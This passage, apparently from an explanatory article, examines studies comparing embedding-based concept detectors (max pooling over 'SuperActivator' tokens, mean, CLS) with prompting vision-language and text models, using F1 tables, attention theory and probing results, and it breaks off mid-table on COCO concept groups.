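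The mean comes second in every row, but with CLIP's embeddings the CLS token beats it for three of the four vectors. This may be because CLIP is trained to match a summary of the whole picture to a caption.

Goldberg and colleagues chose the two remaining settings, the layer and the threshold, on the validation data. They did this separately for every concept and every rule, so that no rule had to use a layer better suited to another. For the maximum rule, they computed the highest patch score in each validation picture and chose the threshold with the best F1.

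Suppose three pictures with dogs have maxima of 3.0, 2.1 and 1.2, and two without have 1.5 and 0.9. A threshold of 2 detects two of the three dog pictures with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.80. A threshold of 1 detects all three with one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.86, so the detector uses a threshold of 1. The search needs a label for each validation picture, even when the concept vector came from clustering.

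The resulting SuperActivator detector is ordinary max pooling with a tuned threshold, a procedure earlier studies had also used. The new part is a claim about how the scores are distributed, which would explain why the procedure works.

### Most of the dog looks like background

To test the claim, Goldberg and colleagues compared two sets of patch scores for each concept. The in-concept scores come from patches labelled as showing the concept, and the out-of-concept scores come from patches in pictures without it. Both sets exclude background patches from pictures that contain the concept, because attention may have passed information about a dog, for example, to the grass beside it.

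The out-of-concept scores roughly follow a bell curve around zero. In early layers, the in-concept scores overlap this curve almost completely. In deeper layers, most of them still fall within it, but a small group moves far to the right and forms a long tail. The study calls the tokens in this tail SuperActivators.

Separation can be measured as the share of in-concept scores above the 98th percentile of the out-of-concept scores. This share would be 2% if the concept made no difference. On OpenSurfaces, a collection of photographs labelled by material, the average share rises through the early layers and levels off at no more than about 40%. So on average, about 60% or more of the patches that show a material, such as leather or granite, score no higher than the top 2% of patches without it. The mean does badly because it combines a few strong signals with many patches that carry little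 information.

The maximum needs only one strong patch per picture, and most pictures of a concept have at least one patch of it above the 98th percentile. Goldberg and colleagues present this as evidence of good coverage, but it is weaker than it sounds because, by definition, 2% of the patches in pictures without the concept also exceed that line, which is about five in a picture of 256 patches. A detector with its threshold there would probably flag most pictures, with or without the concept. Its real threshold has to be higher, and its F1 at that higher threshold is better evidence that the tail covers most pictures.

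### How attention could stretch the tail

Goldberg and colleagues also offer a theory of where the tail comes from, based on the attention between patches.

Write xᵢ for the vector of patch *i*, *v* for a concept direction of length 1, and sᵢ = v · xᵢ for the patch's score. An attention head is concept-aligned if it meets two conditions. Patches with high scores give more weight to other patches with high scores, and the information they take in raises their own scores further. In terms of the head's weight matrices, the combined query and key matrices equal γvvᵀ plus a remainder, and the combined value and output matrices equal λvvᵀ plus a remainder, with γ and λ both positive. If the remainders are zero and nothing else in the layer changes the score, the score of patch *i* goes from layer *l* to the next as follows:

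sᵢ(l+1) = sᵢ(l) + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ(l), where αᵢⱼ = e^(γ sᵢ sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(γ sᵢ sₖ)

Each patch's new score is its original score plus λ times a weighted average of all the patch scores in the image, with weights αᵢⱼ that sum to 1.

With γ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0 in the picture with the dog become 0.53, 0.64 and 3.70. All of them rise because the strong patch contributes to every patch. The strong patch rises most because its attention weight on itself is 44%, while the weakest patches' weight on it is only 26%. The gap between the top two scores grows from 2.80 to 3.06. In the picture without a dog, the highest score rises from 0.9 to 1.33, so the difference between the two pictures' highest scores grows from 2.10 to 2.37, and the pictures become easier to separate.

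The first theorem states that this always happens. If patch *a* scores higher than patch *b* and Δ is the difference between them, then

Δ(l+1) = (1 + λγV̄) Δ(l), with V̄ > 0

In the proof, the weighted average of the scores for patch *i* is a function f(t), with weights proportional to e^(t sⱼ) and t = γsᵢ. Its derivative f′(t) is the variance of the scores under those weights, which is positive unless all the scores are equal. Of two patches, the one with the higher score therefore receives the higher average, so the gap between them widens and their order never changes. V̄ is this variance averaged over the interval between the two patches' values of t.

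A second theorem describes where the gaps grow fastest. The derivative of the growth rate with respect to the score is λγ² times the third central moment of the attention-weighted scores, a measure of how lopsided they are. When there are many low scores and a few very high ones, this moment is positive, and the gaps near the top grow faster than those near the bottom. In the example, the gap between the top two scores grew by 9.2% and the gap between 0.1 and 0.2 by 7.9%. Over many layers, this difference separates the highest scores from the rest.

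The gaps don't keep growing forever. As they widen, each patch gives almost all its attention to the patch with the highest score or, if its own score is negative, to the one with the lowest. Scores with the same sign then change by nearly the same amount. If the highest score is 100 and another is 90, and both patches attend only to the highest, then λ = 0.5 adds 50 to each. The gap is still 10, but the ratio has risen from 0.90 to 0.93. With more layers the ratio approaches 1, and the difference between them is multiplied by about 1/(1 + λ) at each layer. The tail would then no longer stand out in relative terms. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers to reach that point.

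### What the theory assumes

The theory represents each concept by one direction, which stays the same from layer to layer. According to the researchers' summary on the DebugML blog, it also assumes that every layer has at least one concept-aligned head. It needs some initial skew, because attention can only stretch an existing tail. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain where this skew comes from.

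This last gap matters for detection because the equation applies to any direction with aligned heads and increases any skew already in the scores. If a few patches of a fox start out with high scores for "dog", the same mechanism raises them too. The theory can explain why extreme scores become more extreme, but the accuracy of the tail has to come from whatever made the right patches score higher at the start.

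The other parts of each layer also affect the scores. DebugML summarizes the effect by noting that nearly the same results hold if the concept's signal is large enough. The condition is demanding. Let Ξ be the largest disturbance to the attention logits γsᵢsⱼ, *R* the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the picture, and *E* the largest change to any score from other sources. The gap then grows as before, except for an error of up to

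½ λ (e^(4Ξ) − 1) R + 2E

The first part is about a quarter of λR when Ξ = 0.1, but more than three times λR when Ξ = 0.5, and growth is then guaranteed only if γV̄ is above 3. Attention logits in a trained model probably vary by half a unit for many reasons other than the concept. The formula describes the worst case, so gaps may still grow when the guarantee fails, but for real models the theorem is closer to a plausible explanation of that growth than a proof of it.

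Goldberg and colleagues tested the assumption about the heads by measuring how strongly each head is aligned with each concept and comparing the result with 5,000 random directions that had similar statistics. Every concept had at least one significantly aligned head in every model, with a median of six and a maximum of nine. These heads became rarer toward the final layers, so the assumption of one in every layer holds only approximately. For nearly all the concepts tested, removing the aligned heads narrowed the gap between the tail and the typical scores more than removing random heads did.

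The researchers also built artificial heads with known values of γ and λ and applied each one 100 times to 200 made-up tokens with skewed scores. Stronger alignment made the gaps grow faster and the equalization happen sooner, while noise delayed both and could reverse the growth. This confirms that the mathematics works with full vectors as well as single scores. The heads were built to satisfy the assumptions, so the test is not evidence that trained models satisfy them.

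### How much of the tail, and at what depth

The maximum can work well whether the reliable scores are confined to a small tail or nearly all dog patches score well above the background. To tell these cases apart, Goldberg and colleagues kept the maximum but set the threshold so that a fraction δ of the in-concept scores in the validation data exceeded it. In the second case, a large δ would do no harm. But for most concepts, F1 peaked when δ was 5 to 10% and then declined. Raising δ lowers the threshold, which lets in more real dog patches but also more false alarms.

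The sweep rules out broad separation. It is weaker evidence for an unusually long tail, because a detector that takes the maximum over many patches needs a high threshold, and therefore a small δ, even without one. Suppose that each picture has 256 patches, that background scores follow a standard bell curve, and that dog patches follow the same curve shifted up by 1. At δ = 50%, the threshold is 1. About 16% of background patches exceed it, roughly 41 per picture, so the detector would flag every picture. If the patches are independent, raising the threshold to 3 cuts false alarms to 29% of the pictures without dogs, but δ is then only 2.3%.

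The comparison with the mean is more informative. If about 50 patches showed the dog in this invented case, the mean would separate the pictures better than the maximum, because averaging over many patches cancels independent noise. In the real data, the maximum does much better than the mean, which a simple shift of this kind can't explain. Part of the difference may come from noise that neighbouring patches share, which averaging doesn't cancel. Still, the difference and the measured distributions together are good evidence for the tail explanation.

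The exact fraction isn't critical for most datasets. With δ fixed at 10% for every concept, F1 with Llama's separators fell from 0.827 to 0.803 on COCO and from 0.823 to 0.777 on Pascal, still above every alternative. The exception was PERSUADE, a set of student essays labelled for counterclaims and rebuttals, where F1 fell from 0.639 to 0.516, below the CLS rule's 0.551. Most samples containing a concept had at most about one SuperActivator for every five tokens labelled with that concept.

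Detection in images improves with depth, levels off around the middle layers and declines slightly at the last one. With Llama's separators, the best layer for most individual concepts is at 78% or 90% of the model's depth. These are neighbouring points among the nine depths tested, so the true optimum could lie anywhere around them. In text, the best layer varies more between concepts, and detection of some concepts peaks much earlier.

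The best fraction, δ, depends somewhat on depth. In the earliest layers, the smallest fractions work best. In the later image layers, where detection is most accurate, the best δ for a concept tends to be between 10 and 30%, higher than the overall figure of 5 to 10%. At every depth, the best δ was almost never 50% or above, so both figures support the conclusion that a minority of the patches carries the reliable signal.

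Sparse autoencoder features do not show the tail effect. With the features for CLIP, the maximum and the mean did equally well within the margin of error (0.578 and 0.579 on COCO), and the choice of δ mattered little. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the penalty used in training removes weak responses and shrinks strong ones, which would leave less contrast between the top scores and the moderate ones. They had only one such autoencoder for images, at a single depth, so the exception could also be specific to that layer or autoencoder.

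## How the two detectors score on the same data

Taking the maximum makes the best use of patch scores, but asking the model might still work better than any score. Goldberg and colleagues ran both kinds of detector on the same samples, with these collections:

| Dataset | Samples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5,000 everyday photographs | 29 objects and groups of objects |
| Pascal | 4,503 photographs | 83 objects, parts and materials |
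| OpenSurfaces | 3,578 photographs | 26 materials and surfaces |
| PERSUADE | 8,868 essays by US school students | Counterclaim and rebuttal |
| El Capitan | 2,232 customer reviews of an Apple operating system | 9 topics, such as speed and installation |
| GoEmotions | 5,427 Reddit comments | 14 emotions |
| CLEVR | 1,000 computer-generated images, each of one object | 3 colours and 3 shapes |
| iSarcasm | 1,734 tweets and rewrites, expanded into short posts | Sarcasm |

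The totals include the training and validation samples, so the test sets are smaller. The first six datasets are the main ones. Goldberg and colleagues treated CLEVR and iSarcasm as controlled extras because artificial samples can contain patterns that natural ones don't. GoEmotions is also partly artificial, since GPT-4o wrote neutral sentences around selected comments so that the emotion would be in a known part of the text.

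Each dataset gets one score per detector, a weighted average of the F1 scores for its concepts:

weighted F1 = Σ n(c) F1(c) / Σ n(c)

Here n(c) is the number of test samples that contain concept *c*. Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.90 for "person", which appears in 500 pictures, and 0.40 for "umbrella", which appears in 50. The plain average is 0.65, but the average weighted by n(c) is 0.85. A detector can therefore do badly on rarer concepts and still have a high weighted average. The researchers also excluded the rarest concepts, those with fewer than 100 to 300 samples, depending on the dataset.

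The 95% intervals come from a bootstrap. The experimenter draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score. The middle 95% of the scores from many such draws form the interval.

### The ranking on images

These are the scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. The three embedding detectors use linear separators, the strongest concept vectors in the study for most image sets:

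| Dataset | Prompt | Mean | CLS | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.686 | 0.671 | 0.566 | 0.827 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.491 | 0.514 | 0.455 | 0.567 |
| Pascal | 0.680 | 0.709 | 0.644 | 0.823 |
| CLEVR | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.997 |

Prompting beats the CLS detector on all four datasets. It beats the mean detector on COCO and CLEVR but does worse than it on OpenSurfaces and Pascal. The maximum detector beats prompting on every dataset, by 14 points on COCO and Pascal, 8 on OpenSurfaces and 1 on CLEVR. The intervals on these scores are at most ±0.015.

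Whether embeddings beat prompting depends on how the experimenter reads the embeddings. With the same model and pictures, asking Llama works better than using only the CLS token but worse than taking the maximum.

Most of the small differences between prompting and the mean are uncertain. The two detectors' intervals overlap on COCO and OpenSurfaces and just touch on CLEVR, and the mean is clearly ahead only on Pascal. Comparing separate intervals is imprecise, though, because both detectors score the same pictures, and an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. Resampling the pictures and recomputing the difference each time would cancel much of this shared variation and might settle the close cases.

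F1 also compresses differences near the top of its range. If a detector makes *E* errors of either kind and finds the concept correctly *T* times, then F1 = 2*T* / (2*T* + *E*), which rearranges to

E / T = 2 (1 − F1) / F1

A single concept with the COCO scores in the table would have 92 errors per 100 correct detections with prompting and 42 with the maximum. With the CLEVR scores, it would have 2.6 with prompting and 0.6 with the maximum. The one-point lead on CLEVR is therefore a large relative reduction in errors but a small absolute one, because each image contains one plain object and there is little to get wrong. Both detectors are poor on OpenSurfaces, where prompting makes 207 errors per 100 correct detections and the maximum makes 153.

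Part of the maximum's lead over prompting comes from the linear separators, which learn from labelled patches. On COCO, the lead is 14 points with linear separators, 7 with mean prototypes, and 4 with either kind of cluster-based vector. Goldberg and colleagues tested four kinds of vector on each of the three main image sets, so each rule has twelve comparisons with prompting. The maximum beats prompting in all twelve, the mean in four, and the CLS token in none.

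### CLIP without a language model

CLIP ViT-L/14, the other image model in the study, cannot answer a question at all. Its embedding detectors still give a useful comparison with Llama's answers. The scores for CLIP again use linear separators:

| Dataset | Llama, prompt | CLIP, mean | CLIP, CLS | CLIP, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.686 | 0.681 | 0.702 | 0.791 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.491 | 0.523 | 0.499 | 0.557 |
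| Pascal | 0.680 | 0.698 | 0.746 | 0.824 |
| CLEVR | 0.987 | 0.805 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

CLIP's maximum beats Llama's answers on every image set, by more than 10 points on COCO and 14 on Pascal. A detector for these concepts evidently doesn't need a language model if it has labelled examples to learn from. Llama's vectors aren't much better than CLIP's for this job. With the maximum, they lead by 3.6 points on COCO and 1 point on OpenSurfaces, and are level with CLIP's on Pascal.

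CLIP's CLS detector scores higher than prompted Llama on all four datasets, although only the lead on Pascal is outside the intervals. The clear advantage of prompting over "the CLS detector" in the first table therefore applies to Llama's CLS token, not CLIP's.

On COCO, CLIP's sparse autoencoder features score well below Llama's answers even when the detector takes the maximum of their scores. So an embedding detector needs a good concept vector as well as a good way to combine the scores.

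### How the baselines changed between versions

In the first version of their paper, from December 2025, Goldberg and colleagues reported a different order among the baselines. The following scores are again for Llama with linear separators:

| Detector | COCO, first version | COCO, revised | Pascal, first version | Pascal, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.69 | 0.686 | 0.68 | 0.680 |
| Random token | 0.61 | 0.412 | 0.66 | 0.450 |
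| Last token | 0.68 | 0.361 | 0.60 | 0.463 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.671 | 0.59 | 0.709 |
| CLS | 0.57 | 0.566 | 0.65 | 0.644 |
| Maximum | 0.83 | 0.827 | 0.82 | 0.823 |

Three rows barely change between the old and revised figures, while the other three change by 12 to 32 points. The revised figures for the last patch are more believable than the old ones, in which one corner of a photograph revealed its contents almost as well as Llama's answer did, and it's hard to see why it should.

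In the first version, prompting beat the mean on every image set, and Goldberg and colleagues described it as typically the strongest method after their own. In the revision, they write that the strongest alternative varies. They also describe the threshold search differently, mentioning a fixed grid of percentiles as an example in the first version and using a continuous search in the revision. A coarse grid could hurt a rule whose best threshold falls between two grid points, but it is unclear whether this caused the change in ranking.

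Either way, the main result held, but the ranking of the runners-up changed. Anyone citing the study for "prompting beats averaged embeddings" should check which version the claim comes from.

### Prompting does worse on text

On the text datasets, prompting comes last in every row. The table again uses linear separators, and Qwen stands for Qwen3-Embedding-4B:

| Dataset | Model | Prompt | Mean | CLS | Maximum |
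|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | Llama | 0.286 | 0.510 | 0.551 | 0.639 |
| PERSUADE | Qwen | 0.493 | 0.520 | 0.523 | 0.586 |
| El Capitan | Llama | 0.512 | 0.524 | 0.580 | 0.696 |
| El Capitan | Qwen | 0.533 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.696 |
| GoEmotions | Llama | 0.252 | 0.275 | 0.348 | 0.449 |
| GoEmotions | Qwen | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.343 | 0.466 |
| iSarcasm | Llama | 0.789 | 0.859 | 0.892 | 0.918 |
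| iSarcasm | Qwen | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.917 | 0.885 |

The intervals are wider than for images, up to ±0.029 on the first three datasets and ±0.047 on iSarcasm. In some cases, prompting therefore trails the mean by an amount within the noise, but on the first three datasets it trails the maximum by more than the noise.

Llama scores 0.286 on PERSUADE, lower than the 0.422 from a detector that uses the score of a single random word. The random word probably carries little information, but its detector has a threshold, and a low enough threshold labels every essay "present". If a share *p* of the essays contains the concept, labelling them all "present" gives an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*), or 0.40 when *p* is a quarter. A detector that chooses its threshold on labelled data can always get roughly this score. The prompted detector has no threshold to lower, so it can score less.

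One possible reason Llama did so badly is the prompt's layout. The template puts the question before the essay, so up to 800 words separate the question from the reply. One essay is a letter that begins "Dear Senator" and argues against the electoral college. After reading it, a chat model may well comment on the letter rather than answer "Yes", and the detector counts any reply other than "Yes" as "absent". Another possible reason is that the prompt doesn't define "counterclaim" and "rebuttal", which are technical labels. F1 alone can't separate these causes, but precision, recall and the share of plain "Yes" replies would help.

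The labels cause a different problem on the El Capitan reviews. One of the nine topics is "el capitan", the name of the product that all the reviews are about. A model can reasonably answer "Yes" every time it is asked whether the concept of El Capitan is present, but the annotators marked only the reviews in which they considered it a topic.

It's also unclear which model produced the prompted scores in the Qwen rows. Llama answered every question about images, and it is the only model in the main experiments known to generate text. But the Qwen rows' prompted scores can't be copies of Llama's, because they are 21 points higher on PERSUADE. Goldberg and colleagues state that they query "the corresponding model" when it supports prompting. The only Qwen model they list is Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which outputs vectors rather than text, and they name no other on their blog, DebugML. A related model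 that generates text may have answered the questions, but that is a guess. Until the researchers identify the model, the Llama rows can be treated as a comparison of one model's answers with its own embeddings, but the Qwen rows can't.

### One exception in 48

The comparison covers 48 combinations of six datasets (three of images and three of text), two models for each dataset and four kinds of concept vector. The maximum has the highest F1 of all the methods in 47 of them. The exception is PERSUADE with Qwen's cluster-based separators, where prompting scores 0.493 and the maximum scores 0.479, but their intervals overlap.

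Of the 48 comparisons, twelve use CLIP, which has no prompted score. In the other 36, the maximum beats prompting 35 times, though the intervals overlap in three of these. This count overstates the evidence against prompting, because the prompted score doesn't depend on the concept vector and so each one is reused in four comparisons. There are only nine prompted scores, six from Llama and three from the unidentified Qwen model, all apparently obtained with one question template.

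The headline improvement on DebugML, up to 0.14 in F1, is measured against the best alternative in each case, which is not always prompting. Prompting is the best alternative on COCO, where the margin is 0.141. On PERSUADE, the maximum scores 0.353 higher than Llama's answers but only 0.088 higher than the CLS detector.

The count of 48 excludes the two extra datasets, CLEVR and iSarcasm. On CLEVR, the maximum is best in six of eight combinations and ties in one. On iSarcasm, it is best in one of eight, and prompting beats it in four. The CLS detector beats prompting in all eight.

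Goldberg and colleagues suspect that their method of generating the iSarcasm posts left artifacts. One plausible source is the difference in GPT-4o's instructions, which were to place the original tweet inside a literal train of thought for a sarcastic post and to expand the idea slightly for a sincere one. In the published example, the sentence it added to the sarcastic tweet begins with a capital letter, while the sincere version is all lower case. If such differences are common, they run through the whole post, and a detector that averages over all the words will pick them up, while one that depends on a few words will benefit less. That would make the iSarcasm results a poor test of how sarcasm itself is represented.

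### The vector has to fit what it scores

CLS trails the mean on Llama's images, apart from a tie on CLEVR, but leads it on text. The reason is probably in how the researchers built the two detectors. On text, the "CLS" embedding is just an average of the word embeddings. The score of an average is the average of the scores:

v · (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n = (v · z₁ + … + v · zₙ) / n

Apart from details of normalization, the two rules therefore do the same calculation on text but differ in the concept vector *v*. The researchers trained *v* on individual words for the mean, and on averages of whole passages for CLS, which are what the detector later scores. With Llama's separators, training on averages raised F1 from 0.510 to 0.551 on PERSUADE, from 0.524 to 0.580 on El Capitan and from 0.275 to 0.348 on GoEmotions.

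The same point applies to the last-token rule, which does badly on those three datasets. It takes a vector trained on the tokens that express the concept and applies it to the last token, which usually doesn't express it. A vector trained on last-token embeddings might do much better, and the next experiment used one.

### Asking first and then probing

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, compared a language model's answers with probes and with a combination of the two. Both researchers worked at OpenAI, and they used a version of GPT-4o. Their aim was to monitor text for problems such as harassment, so the experiments include no images. They used these test sets:

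| Task | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage contain harassment? | 149 | 373 |
| Does the passage contain violence? | 222 | 300 |
| Is the answer to a factual question correct? | 1,013 | 1,017 |
| Is the film review positive? | 871 | 835 |

The first two tasks use 2,610 passages that experts labelled by hand. For the third, GPT-4o answered each question five times, and another prompted model graded the answers against an answer key. The researchers kept only questions on which all five answers were right or all five were wrong. A probe could therefore succeed without checking the answers, by learning which kinds of question GPT-4o tends to get wrong, even though the training and test data share no questions.

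A plain probe in this study is a logistic regression on the embedding of the passage's last token. In prompted probing, the experimenter first puts the passage into a prompt that ends with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". The experimenter then applies a trained probe to the model's embedding at the point where the answer would begin.

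Prompted probing separates the effect of asking the question from the effect of how the embedding is read, which a direct comparison of prompts and probes mixes together. The model's own answer amounts to a linear classification of its final embedding, with the fixed weights of the tokens "Yes" and "No". A prompted probe keeps the same model and question but replaces these weights with ones learned from labelled examples, and it can use an earlier layer. If it beats the model's answer, the gain comes from reading the embedding differently. If it beats a plain probe, which doesn't use the question, the gain comes from the question, which has led the model to compute something more relevant to the task.

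Tillman and Mossing found that asking the model directly was a reasonable baseline, but that probes could substantially outperform it when they had enough training data. Adding the question to the prompt improved the probes significantly, especially when training examples were few or when the test passages differed in kind from the training passages. For the second case, they trained on English passages and tested on other languages, or the reverse, and did the same with conversations and other text. They recommend prompted probing whenever the extra computation is feasible.

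This result weakens the idea that prompting and embeddings are competing approaches. The SuperActivator study compares the model's answers with embeddings of inputs that came without a question. If GPT-4o's behaviour on text carries over to images, some of the best embedding detectors for a vision-language model would use vectors computed after the question. In Llama 3.2 Vision, they would have to use the word vectors, because the question does not affect the image patch vectors.

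A plain probe adds almost no computation if the model has to process the passage anyway. The computation needed for a prompt depends on where it names the category. If the category comes before the passage, the model has to process the whole prompt again for each category, because every later embedding depends on the earlier words. If the category appears only after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, a question of 40 tokens and ten categories, this reduces the total from 10,400 tokens to about 1,400.

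The researchers favour sparse autoencoders where prompting is too expensive. They trained one with 512,000 features on GPT-4o's embeddings. They took each feature's maximum over all tokens, kept the thousand or so features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on those. This outperformed a probe on the raw embeddings. Goldberg and colleagues got much weaker results with their autoencoder for CLIP, but they had to match each concept to a single feature. A classifier that combines a thousand features can represent a concept even if no single feature corresponds to it.

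Tillman and Mossing found that probes on the mean embedding of a passage did substantially worse than probes on the last token, whereas in the SuperActivator study the mean beat the last token on all three main text sets. Tillman and Mossing trained and tested their last-token probes on last-token embeddings, so the conflict supports the idea that a vector works best on the kind of embedding it was trained on, although the two studies also differ in model and task.

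### Class names against labelled images

A third comparison keeps the image embeddings fixed and changes only what they are compared with. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP and its successors, which have separate encoders for images and text and don't generate answers. The task was to choose the correct class out of 1,000 for each picture in ImageNet-1k, a standard image-recognition dataset. Accuracy is a sensible measure here because each classifier gives every picture exactly one label.

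The language-based classifier uses CLIP's text matching and averages the vectors of seven or eight phrases per class, so that less depends on any one phrase. The vision-only classifier uses no text. It finds the *k* labelled training images whose vectors are closest to the picture's and picks the most common class among them, a method called k-nearest neighbours. In the table, "cleaner" stands for the 73% of test images on whose labels annotators agreed. The figures are percentages:

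| Model | Text, all images | Neighbours, all images | Text, cleaner | Neighbours, cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 77.0 | 80.4 | 87.1 | 89.4 |
| SigLIP | 83.0 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 84.6 | 85.6 | 93.4 | 93.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.1 | 86.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 |

On all the test images, the nearest-neighbour classifier scores higher than the text classifier for every model, by between 1.1 and 3.4 points. On the cleaner images, its lead for SigLIP 2 shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.1, and for OpenCLIP the text classifier scores higher. One explanation is that the training and test images share labelling habits. If annotators often confuse two kinds of sheep, a picture's nearest neighbours will often have the same wrong label, and the nearest-neighbour classifier will be marked correct for repeating it. The text classifier doesn't have this advantage. But annotators also agree more on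 easy pictures, which leave less room for any difference between the classifiers, and the table can't separate the two effects.

Nearest-neighbour classification also needs many labels. With one labelled image per class, SigLIP 2 reached only 46.6%. Ten per class gave 73.4%, a hundred gave 82.6%, and it matched text-based classification somewhere between 250 and 500. Radford and colleagues found that a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors needed only about four labelled images per class to match text, on average over their datasets. Part of the difference comes from the method, because a linear classifier learns which directions in the space matter for a class, while nearest-neighbour classification weights every direction equally. The datasets and models also differ, so the number of labels needed to match text varies.

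The wording of the prompt affected accuracy more than the choice between the two classifiers. For SigLIP 2, the language-based classifier's accuracy on all images ranged from 79.9% with "a origami" before the class name to 84.5% with "itap of a", where "itap" is photography-forum shorthand for "I took a picture". This 4.6-point range is three times the gap by which the language-based classifier trailed the neighbour-based one. Averaging the phrases, including the low-scoring ones, gave higher accuracy than any one phrase alone.

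The phrase that scores best for a class can be a poor description of its images. For "polecat", the origami phrase reached 84% and no other phrase exceeded 52%, although the dataset contains no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images labelled "polecat" are labelled correctly, so a phrase that shifts the text vector in an arbitrary direction may fit the wrong labels better. An experimenter who chooses a prompt by its score on badly labelled data may unknowingly choose one that fits the labelling errors.

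Overall accuracy does not show how much the results differ between classes. When Volkov and colleagues gave each classifier its best settings for every class, the text classifier was 30 to 50 percentage points more accurate on some classes, and the neighbour classifier was ahead by as much on others. The text classifier tended to be more accurate on classes whose members look very different from one another, such as wigs, where a new example may resemble none of the stored ones.

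The researchers combined the two classifiers without further training. They measured each classifier's precision for every class on the training images. When the two disagree about a new picture, the combined classifier takes the prediction with the higher precision. For example, if the text classifier predicts "wolf" with 60% precision for that class, and the neighbour classifier predicts "husky" with 80%, the result is "husky". This raised accuracy from 86.6% for the neighbour classifier alone to 86.9% on all images, and from 93.0% to 93.4% on the cleaner ones.

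The gain is small compared with what a perfect choice could achieve. If someone who knew the right label picked the best classifier, phrase and value of *k* for each picture, accuracy would be 95.6%. That figure is inflated, because with so many attempts per picture some will be right by luck. Even so, the two classifiers' errors overlap far less than you would expect from their similar averages, and precision per class is a crude guide to which one to trust for a given picture.

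## What makes the comparison fair

The maximum detector beat prompting by 14 points on COCO, but it was fitted to COCO's labels, while the prompted detector received no labels. Goldberg and colleagues trained a separator for each of the 29 concepts on patches from inside and outside the annotators' outlines. If each separator has 1,280 entries, the size of a patch vector in Llama's encoder, they fitted about 37,000 numbers to the training labels. They then used the validation labels to choose one of nine depths and one threshold for each concept. The prompted detector used only the concept's name, one question template and a fixed rule for turning the reply into a label.

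Testing on separate pictures stops a detector from scoring well by memorizing its training pictures, but it does not remove this advantage. The test pictures come from the same collection and were labelled with the same habits, so whatever the separator learned about those habits still helps it.

Goldberg and colleagues could have tuned the prompt similarly, by trying nine wordings of the question instead of nine depths and choosing a cut-off on P(yes).

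Much of the lead depends on the outlines, since it shrinks to 4 points with cluster-based vectors, which don't need them. Even these vectors needed labels for the matching step, so the study doesn't compare the zero-shot prompt with any label-free detector.

### What the fixed 10% setting leaves in place

Goldberg and colleagues removed part of the tuning by fixing the tail fraction at 10% for every concept. With Llama's separators, this setting scored 0.803 on COCO and 0.777 on Pascal, still 12 and 10 points above prompting. Tuning the fraction for each concept had added only 2.4 points on COCO and 4.6 on Pascal. The fixed setting beat the strongest baseline on seven of the eight datasets.

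The setting still uses labels, because finding the top 10% of in-concept scores requires validation pictures in which someone has outlined the concept. These outlines give more detail than a yes or no per picture. Each concept still gets its own threshold, and the separators are the same trained ones. In the related sweep over tail fractions, Goldberg and colleagues also used each concept's best validation layer. The 10% figure is at the upper end of the range that worked best for most concepts on these datasets, so anyone using it on new data assumes that the range carries over.

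The experiment also doesn't show how much the prompted detector would gain from tuning its threshold. The embedding detector's small gain can't be used to estimate this, because the 10% rule had already given that detector a sensible threshold. Greedy decoding sets the prompted detector's threshold where "Yes" and "No" have equal logits, which may not suit the concept.

### What a threshold alone can do

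Take an invented test with 1,000 images, 100 of which contain the concept. The model answers "Yes" to 90 of these and to 90 others. A stricter cut-off on its P(yes) keeps 80 of the correct detections and only 20 of the false alarms:

| | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Stricter cut-off | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

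F1 rises by 16 points even though the model and the question are the same. That is more than the maximum's lead over prompting on COCO. The gain depends on the false alarms having a lower P(yes) than most correct detections, and it is impossible to tell from Llama's published F1 scores whether they do.

Greedy decoding also has the wrong cut-off for F1 in principle. Write *T* for the number of correct detections, *M* for the number of images flagged and *P* for the number that contain the concept, so that

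F1 = 2*T* / (*M* + *P*)

If an image contains the concept with probability *q*, flagging it adds an average of 2*q* to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2*q* exceeds the current F1, so the best cut-off on the probability is half the best F1 the detector can reach. In the example, if the best F1 is 0.80, the cut-off should be 0.40. The plain answer flags 80 images that the stricter cut-off leaves out, and only 10 of them contain the concept. Their average probability is 0.125, far below 0.40, so flagging them lowers F1.

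Choosing the more likely of "Yes" and "No" puts the cut-off at 0.50, which maximizes accuracy if the probabilities are right. For a hard concept with a best possible F1 of 0.40, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is 0.20. A model that correctly gives a picture a 30% chance of containing sarcasm or leather will therefore answer "No", which lowers its F1. A model biased towards "Yes" will answer "Yes" too often. A threshold search can fix either problem, but in the SuperActivator study only the embedding detectors had one.

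The prompted detector may not need a separate threshold for every concept. If a model answers "Yes" too often in general, one threshold shared by all concepts corrects much of the problem, and every labelled picture for any concept helps to estimate that threshold. Separate thresholds need more labels but can also adjust for concepts where the model's bias is unusual. No threshold can fix a score that ranks the pictures in the wrong order, which can happen when the question and the label mean different things.

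### "Outdoor" is a bench or a traffic light

Of the 29 COCO concepts in the study, 12 are the names of groups in COCO's list of object classes. "Person" is one of these, but its group has no other members. The list is in *panoptic_coco_categories.json*, a copy of COCO's category file on GitHub. Several groups match their names poorly:

| Concept | Objects in the group | A likely disagreement |
|---|---|---|
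| Outdoor | Traffic light, fire hydrant, stop sign, parking meter, bench | An empty beach doesn't count |
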